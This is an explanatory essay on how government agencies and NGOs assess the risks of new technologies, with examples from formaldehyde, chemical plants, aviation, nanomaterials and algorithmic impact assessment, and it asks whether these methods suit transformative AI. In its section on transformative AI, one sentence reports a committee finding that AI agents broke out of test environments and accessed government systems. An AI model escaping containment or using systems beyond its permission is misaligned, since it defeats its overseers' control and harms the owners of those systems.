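# Government and NGO risk assessment of new technologies, and whether it can handle transformative AI

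## Risk assessment of new technologies and the question advanced AI puts to it

Risk assessment of a new technology means working out what harm it may do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Government agencies do this before they license a medicine, a pesticide or an aircraft. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) do it too, usually to influence a government's decision or to check it afterwards. Officials usually have to decide whether to write a rule when a product is close to market, nobody has used it for long and evidence of harm is limited. Acting too early may block something useful, but a late rule has more to undo because people and firms already depend on the technology.

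Regulators have decades of practice assessing the risks of chemicals, food, drugs and machines, but much less with artificial intelligence. Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems expect effects far larger than those of any one chemical or machine, some of them possibly permanent. Regulators, AI companies and their critics now disagree about whether the established method of risk assessment can handle such effects. Part of the disagreement depends on the meanings of a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

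### Risk, and what falls outside it

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, however unlikely. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how sound the tank is and how many people live downwind. In the simplest calculation, an assessor multiplies probability by severity. If a leak has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill ten people, the expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year, or one death a century on average. For a whole technology, the assessor lists every harmful outcome, does this calculation for each and adds up the results.

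That sum requires knowing what could happen and how probable each outcome is. *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling's commentary on scientific advice to governments, distinguishes four states of knowledge according to which of these two kinds of knowledge, if any, are missing. Stirling starts from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty.

| | Firm probabilities | Doubtful probabilities |
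|---|---|---|
| **Agreed outcomes** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **Disputed or unlisted outcomes** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

Airline safety is a case of risk in this strict sense. Airlines fly so often, and investigators count accidents so carefully, that past accident rates are a fair guide to next year's. Stirling accepts that probabilistic methods work here and for familiar diseases, but warns that averages can still hide surprises.

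Climate policy is a case of uncertainty. Scientists can list many of the outcomes, but Smith and Stern (2011) argue that they cannot supply probabilities good enough for the multiply-and-add calculation. Governments can still act rationally, on their account, by managing the danger without pretending to have the missing numbers. (Smith and Stern call this condition "ambiguity", which for Stirling means something else. The vocabulary is not settled.)

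Stirling uses "ambiguity" to describe cases where experts disagree about which outcomes matter or what question to ask. In his example of genetically modified crops, one adviser may ask which way of farming is safest, while another may ask whether the new crop is any worse than what farmers already grow. Both can answer correctly and still recommend different things, so more data will not settle their disagreement.

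The hardest case is ignorance, when assessors don't know which harms to look for. Halogenated hydrocarbons, which include the old refrigerants, seemed inert and harmless. For years nobody thought to check whether they damaged the ozone layer, so nobody could assign that harm a probability. The first signs came from dissenting scientists, outside any formal assessment.

Deep uncertainty covers everything outside the "risk" cell. It means that people cannot list, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, works with a similar idea. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, assessors sometimes use "deep" for uncertainties that they cannot define well enough to measure, or cannot quantify with the evidence they have at the time. A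 problem may therefore be deeply uncertain this year and an ordinary risk in ten years, once somebody has collected the data.

A precise number does not prove that a problem is one of risk. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, a field with long experience of such calculations. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Some of that spread may exist because the studies addressed different questions, so each was not necessarily worthless on its own terms. But a minister who read only one would not have known how much its result depended on its assumptions. The STEPS Centre, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, adds that interested parties have good reason to pick the assumptions that produce the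 number they like.

Stirling recommends that advisers publish their disagreements and the reasons for them, as members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee do. Civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the minister who eventually saw them, liked them.

### Four kinds of study

Officials use several kinds of study with similar names. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone over a city.

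- A risk assessment estimates how often a drone will fall on somebody and how badly it will hurt them.
- Risk management is the decision about what to do with that estimate: accept it, order the company to fit parachutes, keep drones away from schools, or refuse permission.
- A technology assessment is broader. Its writers, who usually work for a parliament or a government, look at noise, privacy, jobs and the law as well as injuries.
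- A policy impact assessment starts from a proposed rule. Its writers ask what a drone licence would cost companies, how many injuries it would prevent and whether a cheaper rule would do as well.

People argue most about the line between the first two. An engineer can estimate that drones will injure three people a year, but no engineering method shows whether three is acceptable. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took this view of AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), saying that scientists should inform the decision about which risks society accepts, and a government answerable to Parliament should make it. In practice the line blurs, since assessors choose which harms to count before they estimate anything.

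### From environmental statements to risk-based regulation

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they go ahead with a project that would significantly affect the environment. The public can read the draft and comment on it. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a legal study of how lawmakers borrow from older fields, Margot Kaminski stresses that publicity was a major purpose of the law. The Act is purely procedural, so an agency may go ahead with a damaging project as long as it has described the damage honestly.

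Two years later Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to give lawmakers early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Six members of Congress from each party sat on its board. The office opened in 1974 and over its life produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, on subjects from acid rain to nuclear waste. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*, each full assessment offered several policy options and left the choice to Congress.

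The office had no power over any technology and little protection against being closed. Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, called the office wasteful, duplicative and biased against them, and ended its funding in 1995. Its readers seem to have found it useful. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, a New Republic opinion article in favour of reviving the office, cites a 1990 survey in which half of congressional staff rated it "very" useful and none rated it "not useful". The article also recounts how lawmakers returned to the office's 1993 study of weapons of mass destruction after the anthrax letters of 2001, six years after they had closed it. This is good evidence that the work lasted, but weaker evidence that it changed policy in time, since the lawmakers were reading it after the attack.

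Other bodies took over part of the office's work. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent 2020) counts 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, between 2002 and 2019. The older office's 750 included memoranda and workshop papers, so the drop is smaller than it looks. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reported that five House members from both parties introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to bring the office back under a new name and require it to answer lawmakers' technical questions within 14 days. Similar bills have failed since 2019. This one names no budget, and the latest request was $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, compared with $21.9 million for the old office in its last year. Transformer's *How to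 fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* found that company briefings fill much of the gap, in a year when state legislators have introduced 1,346 bills on AI.

European countries copied the American office before it closed and kept their own versions afterwards. Austria's technology assessment unit dates from 1985 and the Dutch one, now the Rathenau Institute, from 1986. Both are part of national academies of science and belong to a European network of bodies that advise parliaments. The Flemish Parliament also founded an institute, in 2000, but abolished it at the start of 2013.

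While parliaments were building advisory offices, regulators were developing practical ways to assess risk and act on it. US agencies developed numerical risk assessment between the 1960s and the 1980s. In 2005, a British review by the businessman Philip Hampton recommended that inspectors focus on the greatest risks, and financial and environmental regulators abroad adopted the idea. By the time lawmakers turned to regulating AI, "risk-based" was the usual way to describe a modern regulation.

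### Kaminski's four models

The shared label hides real differences. Kaminski separates four models of risk regulation, which lawmakers often mix without saying so.

The quantitative model comes from American administrative law. Officials measure a harm, estimate its cost and compare that with the cost of preventing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency works broadly this way when it sets limits for toxic chemicals.

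Under the democratic oversight model, an assessment is meant to give the public a basis for debate before the project begins. The environmental impact statement is the standard example.

The third model, which Kaminski traces to the Hampton review, allocates regulatory effort according to risk. A regulator identifies the risks, decides how much risk to tolerate, scores each firm or activity as high, medium or low risk, and sends inspectors accordingly. She describes the draft of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, as a clear descendant of this model. The draft sorted uses of AI into risk classes and put the heaviest duties on the high-risk ones.

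In the fourth model, enterprise risk management, a company looks for and reduces dangers in its own products for as long as it sells them. Governments can encourage this with guidance, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did for AI in 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework. Much then depends on the company, including whether its employees feel able to challenge a manager.

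These models can conflict. Engineers may list dangers more frankly if they know the list won't be published, which suits enterprise risk management but defeats democratic oversight. A public consultation before launch is hard to repeat every time a company updates its product. "Impact assessment" can mean a public document, a filing for a regulator or an internal company exercise, and Kaminski thinks some disputes over AI law arise because people want different kinds of assessment.

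She found that AI rules at the time relied mostly on enterprise risk management and a light form of the Hampton approach, so much of the assessment would stay inside the company. Lawmakers have since moved slightly towards disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Publishing a framework still discloses less than publishing every assessment made under it.

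Kaminski does not claim her list is complete. She leaves out the regulation of nuclear reactors, in which a central regulator controls the design in great detail, because the AI laws she studied did not draw on it.

### Reformist assessment

Most work under all four models is reformist assessment, in which assessors take a technology's adoption for granted and try to reduce its harms without asking whether it should exist. Engineers who test seat belts and crumple zones, for example, assume that people will drive. Reformist assessors can still reject individual products, as drug regulators regularly do, but they don't reject the practice of making drugs.

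"Reformist" here describes a starting assumption and is not a criticism. Writers in the field rarely use the word. Many say "risk-based" instead. Kaminski, who thinks lawmakers should sometimes consider not using a technology at all, borrows "techno-correctionist" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not specify how such a system would work or whether it would think at all like a person. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so it exists by definition. People disagree about whether it is already becoming transformative or soon will.

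The possible effects of AI fall into several cells of Stirling's table. A hospital can count how often a program misreads X-rays and treat the errors as ordinary risk. Experts can describe what would happen if criminals used AI to attack a power grid, but they have little basis for estimating how likely such an attack is. They disagree about whether mass unemployment with higher incomes would count as harm. A general-purpose system that keeps gaining abilities may also do damage that nobody has anticipated. Success in assessing the X-ray program does not show that the same method works for the other cases.

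Disagreement about the method mostly concerns four questions. Can anyone estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to act on it? How should a government make decisions if a loss may be permanent? Would people notice a mistake in time to undo it? And can the assessors reject a technology?

Governments already face these questions. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and that the UK had no definition of acceptable risk and lacked adequate powers to halt a deployment. In the United States, where federal safeguards are largely voluntary, the Commerce Department resorted to export controls in June to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted them within weeks after informal talks (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI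 Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a law that begins with compulsory risk assessment, though he rejects a halt to development as neither feasible nor desirable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His plan would also let regulators block the training or release of a model, a power that few of the assessors in this history have had (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

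## How a government agency assesses a new technology

Many agencies that assess chemicals follow four steps from a 1983 study that specialists call the Red Book. Congress asked for the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, in which scientists, companies and campaigners all criticised the way agencies estimated risk. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) separated the assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do, and set out the assessment in this order:

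1. Hazard identification: does the substance cause a particular harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of that harm change with the amount people take in?
3. Exposure assessment: who comes into contact with the substance, how much of it and for how long?
4. Risk characterisation: given the dose-response and exposure results, how much harm should people expect, and how uncertain is that estimate?

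The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has built the book's principles into its practice ever since, according to the agency's history of its own risk work.

### Formaldehyde, step by step

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in wood glues, plastics, paints and many other products. It is an old chemical, but its assessment is public and still disputed, so the assumptions are easy to see.

An assessor starts by asking whether a substance harms people. Studies of people give the best evidence, but *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, explains that they are scarce because the risk is often low, few people come into contact with the substance, and disease may appear decades later. For most chemicals, assessors therefore rely on tests on rats and mice. There is more human evidence on formaldehyde than on most chemicals. EPA's *Risk Evaluation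 for Formaldehyde* reports that 15 minutes' exposure can irritate the eyes and airways, and that the irritation stops when the exposure ends. Breathing formaldehyde for long periods can worsen asthma, reduce lung function and cause cancer.

The dose-response step is harder. Laboratories usually give one group of animals the highest dose they can tolerate, a second group half as much and a third group none. High doses make an effect easier to detect, but people normally take in far less. The largest experiment the National Academies committee knew of used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that gave tumours to an extra 1% of them. Regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so they have to extend the dose-response curve below anything a laboratory has observed.

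Suppose that 10 parts per million (ppm) of a gas causes cancer in 10% of rats. A straight line from that point down to zero predicts cancer in 1 rat in 10,000 at 0.01 ppm. A threshold model, in which small enough doses cause no cancer, may predict none. Both models can fit the experimental result. In a real case the committee describes, three models were used to estimate the dose of a nitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Their estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold spread.

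When EPA estimates exposure, it first assumes that workers wear no masks or other protective equipment, because some employers break the rules and the rules do not cover some workers, such as the self-employed. For people near factories, it assumed in its model that anyone living 100 to 1,000 metres away breathes the same high concentration for all 78 years of their life. EPA later cited that "extremely conservative" assumption as one reason for deciding that outdoor air did not contribute significantly to the overall finding. A cautious assumption therefore does not always lead to a stricter decision, because officials may discount the resulting estimate.

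Finally, EPA combines the dose and the exposure. For effects other than cancer, it divides the dose at which harm begins by the dose people receive, and calls the result the margin of exposure. If irritation begins at 0.3 ppm and the air in a workshop contains 0.2 ppm, the margin is 1.5. Assessors compare the margin with a benchmark, which they raise when they are less sure that their test subjects represent everyone. The workshop's margin would pass a benchmark of 1 but fail a benchmark of 3.

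EPA's *Revised Draft Unreasonable Risk Determination of the Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* (2025) describes these numbers as only a starting point, to be weighed with whether the effect is reversible, how many people face it and how good the evidence is. The law forbids the agency from considering costs at this stage. EPA found that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk, and that 58 of the 63 uses it examined contribute significantly to that risk. The agency must now write rules to remove it.

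### Default assumptions and the policy inside them

Assessors fill gaps in the evidence with default assumptions. The Red Book lists 25 points in hazard identification, and 13 more in dose-response assessment, where an assessor may have to choose between scientifically plausible options. For example, an assessor may have to decide whether a benign tumour counts as evidence of cancer, or whether to base an estimate on the most sensitive strain of mouse or on all the strains together. The evidence often doesn't settle these questions, so assessors may choose according to how cautious they want to be. The Red Book calls these choices "risk assessment policy".

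EPA's assessment of formaldehyde shows how much can depend on one assumption. The agency's 2005 cancer guidelines tell assessors who do not know how a substance causes cancer to assume that risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls, because this generally protects health better. In December 2025 the agency proposed a threshold approach for formaldehyde instead. In its notice asking for comments, EPA (2025) argued that preventing short-term irritation would also prevent cancer, so it did not need a separate numerical estimate of the cancer risk. The proposal's starting value is 0.3 ppm. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* reports that this nearly doubles the level EPA would allow.

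California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA 2026) objected that formaldehyde damages DNA directly, that scientists have not established how it causes each kind of cancer, and that EPA's own guidelines therefore call for the straight line. EPA had also cut the factor that allows for differences between people, from 3 to 1, and OEHHA objected to that too. One of the main studies behind the new value tested 41 healthy adults aged 20 to 40. About half of them counted as hypersensitive, which helps EPA's case, but the researchers had measured that sensitivity with carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. The World Health Organization used two of the same studies and applied a factor of 5.

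Both sides can cite a scientific panel. A National Academies review agreed with EPA's earlier view that direct damage to DNA plays a part, while only a minority of EPA's chemicals advisers thought the evidence for this sufficient. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, quotes consultants in favour of the change, who say that little formaldehyde gets past the tissues it first touches. Critics at the University of California, San Francisco reply that a threshold assumes zero cancer risk below a chosen level, and the university's Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment says EPA has never proposed this before under the current chemicals law. Comments closed on 2 February 2026, and EPA was still considering the draft when the National Law Review later reported on it.

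The change affects the finding less than the argument might suggest. In its revised draft, EPA no longer finds that five uses endanger workers through the air they breathe, but it keeps all five on the list of contributing uses on other grounds. The change probably matters more for the rules that follow, since 0.3 ppm would become the natural target for workplace air.

People who want less regulation have made the opposite complaint. *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, which Belzer wrote in 1991 as an economist in the White House budget office, argues that agencies pile one cautious assumption on another and present the result as science. When the US workplace safety agency assessed the metal cadmium, it tried five dose-response models. At exposures near the proposed limit, two predicted about one extra cancer death or case per 1,000 people and two predicted almost none. The agency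 based its case for regulation on a single model. Belzer thought it should have shown officials the whole range and let them decide how large a safety margin to add.

That is a fair criticism of how agencies report their results, but it does not show that the cautious models are wrong. Choosing a model for a "best estimate" also takes judgement. The Red Book recommended writing the defaults down in advance, so that companies and the public could see them and an agency could not easily pick a lenient one for a chemical it preferred not to regulate. It advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation. Written defaults did not prevent the formaldehyde dispute, but they allowed critics to check the new draft against them.

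### Accidents that have not happened yet

The four steps suit a substance that harms people through ordinary contact. For a chemical plant that might explode, or a reactor whose core might melt, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into a chain of events, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. They can usually base these estimates on records of smaller failures, such as failed pumps and stuck valves, even if no such disaster is on record.

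An event tree sets out the chain of events that could follow an initial failure. Suppose the cooling pump at a chemical plant fails once in 100 years on average. An automatic shutdown should stop the reaction, and if it doesn't, a containment system should hold the gas. Each safeguard fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed.

| What happens | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pump fails, shutdown works | 1/100 × 99/100 | About 1 in 101 a year |
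| Pump fails, shutdown fails, containment works | 1/100 × 1/100 × 99/100 | About 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Pump fails, shutdown fails, containment fails | 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

The last line holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. They may not if they share a power cable or the same technician maintains both. If containment fails 1 time in 10 when shutdown has failed, the calculation becomes 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which makes the accident ten times as likely. Testing the safeguards separately might not reveal this, because each could still fail 1 time in 100 overall.

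Engineers look for such links deliberately. They also build fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, so a cable that appears in two branches stands out. But a tree contains only the events that somebody thought of. Engineers also need an estimate for every branch, and the failure rate of a valve is much easier to find than the chance that a night-shift operator misreads an alarm. The record of such estimates in nuclear power is mixed. A tree is often useful even when nobody trusts the final number, since an engineer can see which safeguard's failure contributes most to the risk and fix that safeguard.

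### Putting a price on the risk

Suppose the gas would kill 1,000 people. At 1 in a million a year, the expected loss is 0.001 deaths a year. If an agency values preventing one death at $10 million, removing the risk completely is worth $10,000 a year, and halving it is worth $5,000. With the shared cable, the expected loss is ten times higher, so the company could justify spending up to $100,000 a year to remove the risk.

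The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Much of the evidence comes from wages, because dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones. The US Department of Transportation's recent figure is above $13 million.

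The value of a statistical life is useful for comparing a guard rail with a better ambulance service, but the workers whose pay is used to estimate it may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and poor people accept risk for less money because they have less of it. American agencies generally address this difference in income by using one value for everyone. The method was also built for small risks to scattered individuals. A thousand deaths in one town would close its school and businesses too, and the calculation omits those losses unless someone adds them.

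Economists also discount future benefits, usually on the grounds that money can earn a return in the meantime. At 7% a year, $11,500 invested today grows to about $10 million in a century, so on this reasoning an agency that values a life at $10 million should not spend more than $11,500 now to save one life a hundred years from now. The choice of rate matters much more for technologies whose effects take decades to appear than for a seat belt, which starts saving lives soon after it is installed.

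| Discount rate | $10 million in 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $5.1 million | $340,000 | $11,500 |
| 3% | $7.4 million | $2.3 million | $520,000 |
| 2% | $8.2 million | $3.7 million | $1.4 million |

Critics of discounting point out that governments rarely set money aside for the people who will bear the harm. Defenders answer that without discounting, a small benefit that lasted forever would justify almost any sacrifice today.

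In the United States, a White House document called Circular A-4 sets out which discount rates agencies should use. The 2003 version called for calculations at both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version built around 2%. According to the National Law Review, the new default rates fell further for distant effects, to 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172. Agencies had to use this version for proposed rules from March 2024, but the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. President Trump had ordered the change. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, published by EDGI, an advocacy group that favours the lower rate, cites experts who questioned whether an order was enough to make the change.

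Agencies have therefore returned to discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 2003 text allows an extra calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. But in the main calculations, a life saved a century from now counts for about 1/20 as much as one saved today if the rate is 3%, and about 1/870 as much if it is 7%.

 

### How much risk is tolerable

Some regulators set limits on risk directly, so that nobody can trade a very large danger to a few people against savings for everyone else. The UK's Health and Safety Executive uses three bands for a person's yearly chance of death:

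- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually ask for more.
- In between, the company must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

If the accident would kill everyone in the town near the imaginary plant, each resident faces a 1-in-a-million risk of dying from it each year, which is at the edge of the lowest band. The shared cable raises that risk to 1 in 100,000, and the company then has to show that it has done enough to reduce it. The "grossly disproportionate" standard also means that the company may have to spend more than the $100,000 that a simple cost-benefit calculation would justify.

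The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals instead compare a reactor's risks with the other risks people face. An accident at the plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's risk of dying from cancer. Americans' yearly chance of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal is about 5 in 10 million per year. If the imaginary plant were a reactor, its risk would be twice that goal, even with independent safeguards. The goals guide the Commission's rules but are not legal limits for each plant.

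Officials in both countries based their numbers on science and on their own judgment of what people would tolerate. They made that judgment partly by looking at the risks people already accepted.

### Who has to produce the evidence

A limit has little effect if nobody has the data to show whether a product meets it. Procedures differ a good deal in who must supply that data.

| Procedure | Who produces the evidence | What the agency can do |
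|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licence | The plant's owner | Refuse or withdraw the licence |
| US environmental impact statement | The federal agency responsible, often with the developer's help | Proceed, change the project or drop it |
| New medicine | The manufacturer | Refuse approval |
| New chemical in the US | The manufacturer supplies what it has, and EPA estimates the rest | Allow, restrict, demand tests or prohibit |

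An impact statement begins with a short study of whether the effects are likely to be significant. If they are, the agency publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. It then takes comments and issues a final version. Since 2023, developers have been able to write the statement themselves under the agency's supervision. Opponents can sue over a poor statement, though in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference.

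Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which cannot sell a drug without test data. The company tests the drug on animals, then typically on 20 to 100 people, then on a few hundred, and finally on several hundred to a few thousand. The US Food and Drug Administration can stop a trial at any stage and will not approve the drug without substantial evidence that it works. The agency also weighs benefit against harm, so it may accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill.

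The Toxic Substances Control Act treats new chemicals more leniently. A manufacturer must notify EPA at least 90 days before production and submit any safety data it has, but the law doesn't require a basic set of tests, so EPA often has to predict toxicity from similar molecules. The Red Book describes that kind of evidence as best suited to deciding which chemicals to investigate further. Until 2016, a company could start production if EPA did nothing within the 90 days. Now the agency has to reach a finding first, which is safer but slower. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of new chemicals but had fallen further behind its legal deadlines overall.

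EPA must justify any restrictions on chemicals already on the market. It began evaluating formaldehyde in December 2019, finished five years later and reopened part of the work after another year. People kept using the chemical throughout. Missing evidence therefore usually helps keep a chemical on the market, whereas in drug approval it counts against the product.

### Where the method works well

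Aviation and medicines are the best advertisements for risk assessment, and they have several things in common.

Assessors know roughly how people will use the product. Trained pilots fly an airliner between airports, within speed and weight limits that its designers have tested. A medicine comes with a dose and a list of conditions it treats. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other purposes, but the evidence for those uses is weaker. Assessors could list the uses of even formaldehyde, which is found almost everywhere, and there were 63. They can't make such a list for a general-purpose technology, because its users keep inventing new uses.

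Small failures are common enough to learn from. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Few aircraft types will ever fly that long, so nobody can check the figure directly. But engineers can check how often a sensor fails or a crew misreads an instrument. Pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and investigators publish their findings after crashes. Each report helps engineers correct an event tree before the rare combination of failures occurs.

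Harm in both fields is also fairly easy to count. A crash is hard to hide, and a drug trial has a comparison group, so researchers can tell extra heart attacks from the ones that would have happened anyway. Trials can still miss rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can only be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. Among ten million users, that could still mean up to 10,000 cases.

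Regulators need time to notice a mistake and the power to act on it. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people within five months, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. The original assessment, done partly by Boeing's own employees on the regulator's behalf, had failed, but regulators could keep the planes on the ground while engineers corrected the fault. The mistake took longer to notice with the painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it, and the withdrawal came too late for those it had harmed.

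## How non-governmental organisations assess new technologies

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because the law gave them that power. An NGO that had noticed the fault first could have published its findings, written to the regulator or gone to court, but it couldn't have grounded any planes or made Boeing hand over its test results.

An NGO can choose its questions more freely than an agency can. The law required EPA to decide whether formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk. An NGO can ask whether anybody needs a technology, who will profit from it and who will live next to the factory. It can start before any law covers the subject, and it can reject a whole technology, as NGOs that call for bans do. But an agency usually has to publish its reasons and answer comments, and it sometimes has to defend the result in court. An NGO has none of those duties, and its donors may favour certain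 answers.

An NGO's assessment depends heavily on where the NGO gets its data. Environmental Defense, an American environmental group, worked with a chemical company. The AI Now Institute wanted governments to demand information from their own agencies. Newer groups grade AI companies on what they publish, or test AI models with the companies' permission.

### Working with a company: the Nano Risk Framework

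Nanomaterials have particles or structures less than about 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. At that size a substance can behave differently from its ordinary form, so toxicity tests on that form may not apply. Companies were selling nanomaterials in the mid-2000s, when regulators had written few rules for these materials.

In 2005 the head of the chemical company DuPont and the president of Environmental Defense wrote a joint article in the Wall Street Journal, "Let's Get Nanotech Right". As Goode, in *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework*, recounts, the partners put out a draft framework for public review in February 2007 and a final version that summer. The Environmental Defense Fund, as the group is now called, lists six steps for a company with a new nanomaterial:

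1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its life cycle in that use, from raw materials to recycling or disposal.
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess the options for managing them.
5. Decide what to do, and document the decision.
6. Review new information regularly and adapt.

The life-cycle step matters because exposure changes over a product's life. Workers who handle carbon nanotubes as a powder may be exposed to them, even if the nanotubes are later sealed inside a tennis racket and never reach the player. Where data were missing, the partners advised companies to make reasonable worst-case assumptions. DuPont tried the method on several materials, including tiny iron particles that can clean polluted groundwater, and decided not to use the particles at its own sites until it knew more about what happened to them afterwards. The procedure could therefore lead a company to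 reject a use, but the company both evaluated the risk and decided what to do about it, without needing outside agreement.

Twenty groups, including Greenpeace, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the main American trade union federation, rejected the draft framework in April 2007. The Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007) objects to a company and its ally taking over a debate that belonged to the public, but does not criticise any particular step in the framework. The groups refused to take part even as sceptics, because they expected the partners to use their participation to make the framework look legitimate. They also argued that industries had often used voluntary rules to delay binding ones.

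Environmental Defense had a reformist aim, which its representative Gwen Ruta described as gaining nanotechnology's full promise without unintended consequences. The coalition instead wanted government oversight and an open discussion of the technology's wider effects on society, which a better checklist for companies would not have provided.

Later events support the coalition's suspicion of voluntary rules. In 2008 EPA invited companies to report on their nanomaterials. Only about 30 did, and the agency estimated that around 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale went unreported. It made reporting compulsory in 2017. That scheme was separate from the framework, whose own record is harder to judge. The Environmental Defense Fund and DuPont later had the framework translated into Mandarin, French and Spanish, which suggests that people wanted to read it but doesn't show how many companies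 changed a product because of it.

### Designing a procedure for governments: algorithmic impact assessment

By 2018, American public agencies were using software to help decide who got welfare benefits, which defendants stayed in jail and which families a social worker should visit. People often didn't know that a program had played a part. The AI Now Institute, then at New York University, proposed a remedy borrowed partly from the environmental impact statement. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues asked each public agency to:

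- assess its existing and planned systems for bias and other harms
- let outside researchers examine the systems over time
- tell the public about a system before buying it
- invite comments and answer them
- give people a way to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use.

Researchers at Data & Society, another New York institute, studied how such assessments work in other fields. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Moss, Watkins and colleagues listed ten things any assessment must settle, including who conducts it, what triggers it, what the public can see and how people who are harmed get redress. They warned that an "impact" is only what an assessor chooses to measure, and may differ from the harm people suffer. For example, a welfare office might record that its software wrongly stops 2% of payments but miss the evictions that follow. They also argued that an assessment holds nobody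 to account unless an outside body can judge it and demand changes.

Canada adopted a version of AI Now's proposal in a 2019 directive. Federal departments answer a questionnaire about each automated decision system, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. At Level I the effects are usually brief and reversible, while at Level IV they are irreversible and perpetual. Systems at higher levels must meet stricter requirements, such as expert review and having a person make the final decision. Departments have to publish the results. But they assess themselves, and the directive does not require the public comment period or the continuing access for researchers that AI Now wanted.

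By spring 2024 the Canadian government had published only about 20 assessments, while a database compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools in federal use. The public could therefore read an assessment for only a small fraction of the tools. Some of the tools were experiments or older systems that the directive did not cover, so a missing assessment was not necessarily a violation.

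New York City's law on hiring software, in force since 2023, is narrower and requires an independent audit for bias by sex and race. Researchers who checked 391 employers' websites found 18 audits. Employers decide whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell which employers were breaking it. This kind of evidence is about compliance, and there is little evidence on whether people suffer fewer bad decisions where agencies carry out these assessments.

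### Grading AI developers on public evidence

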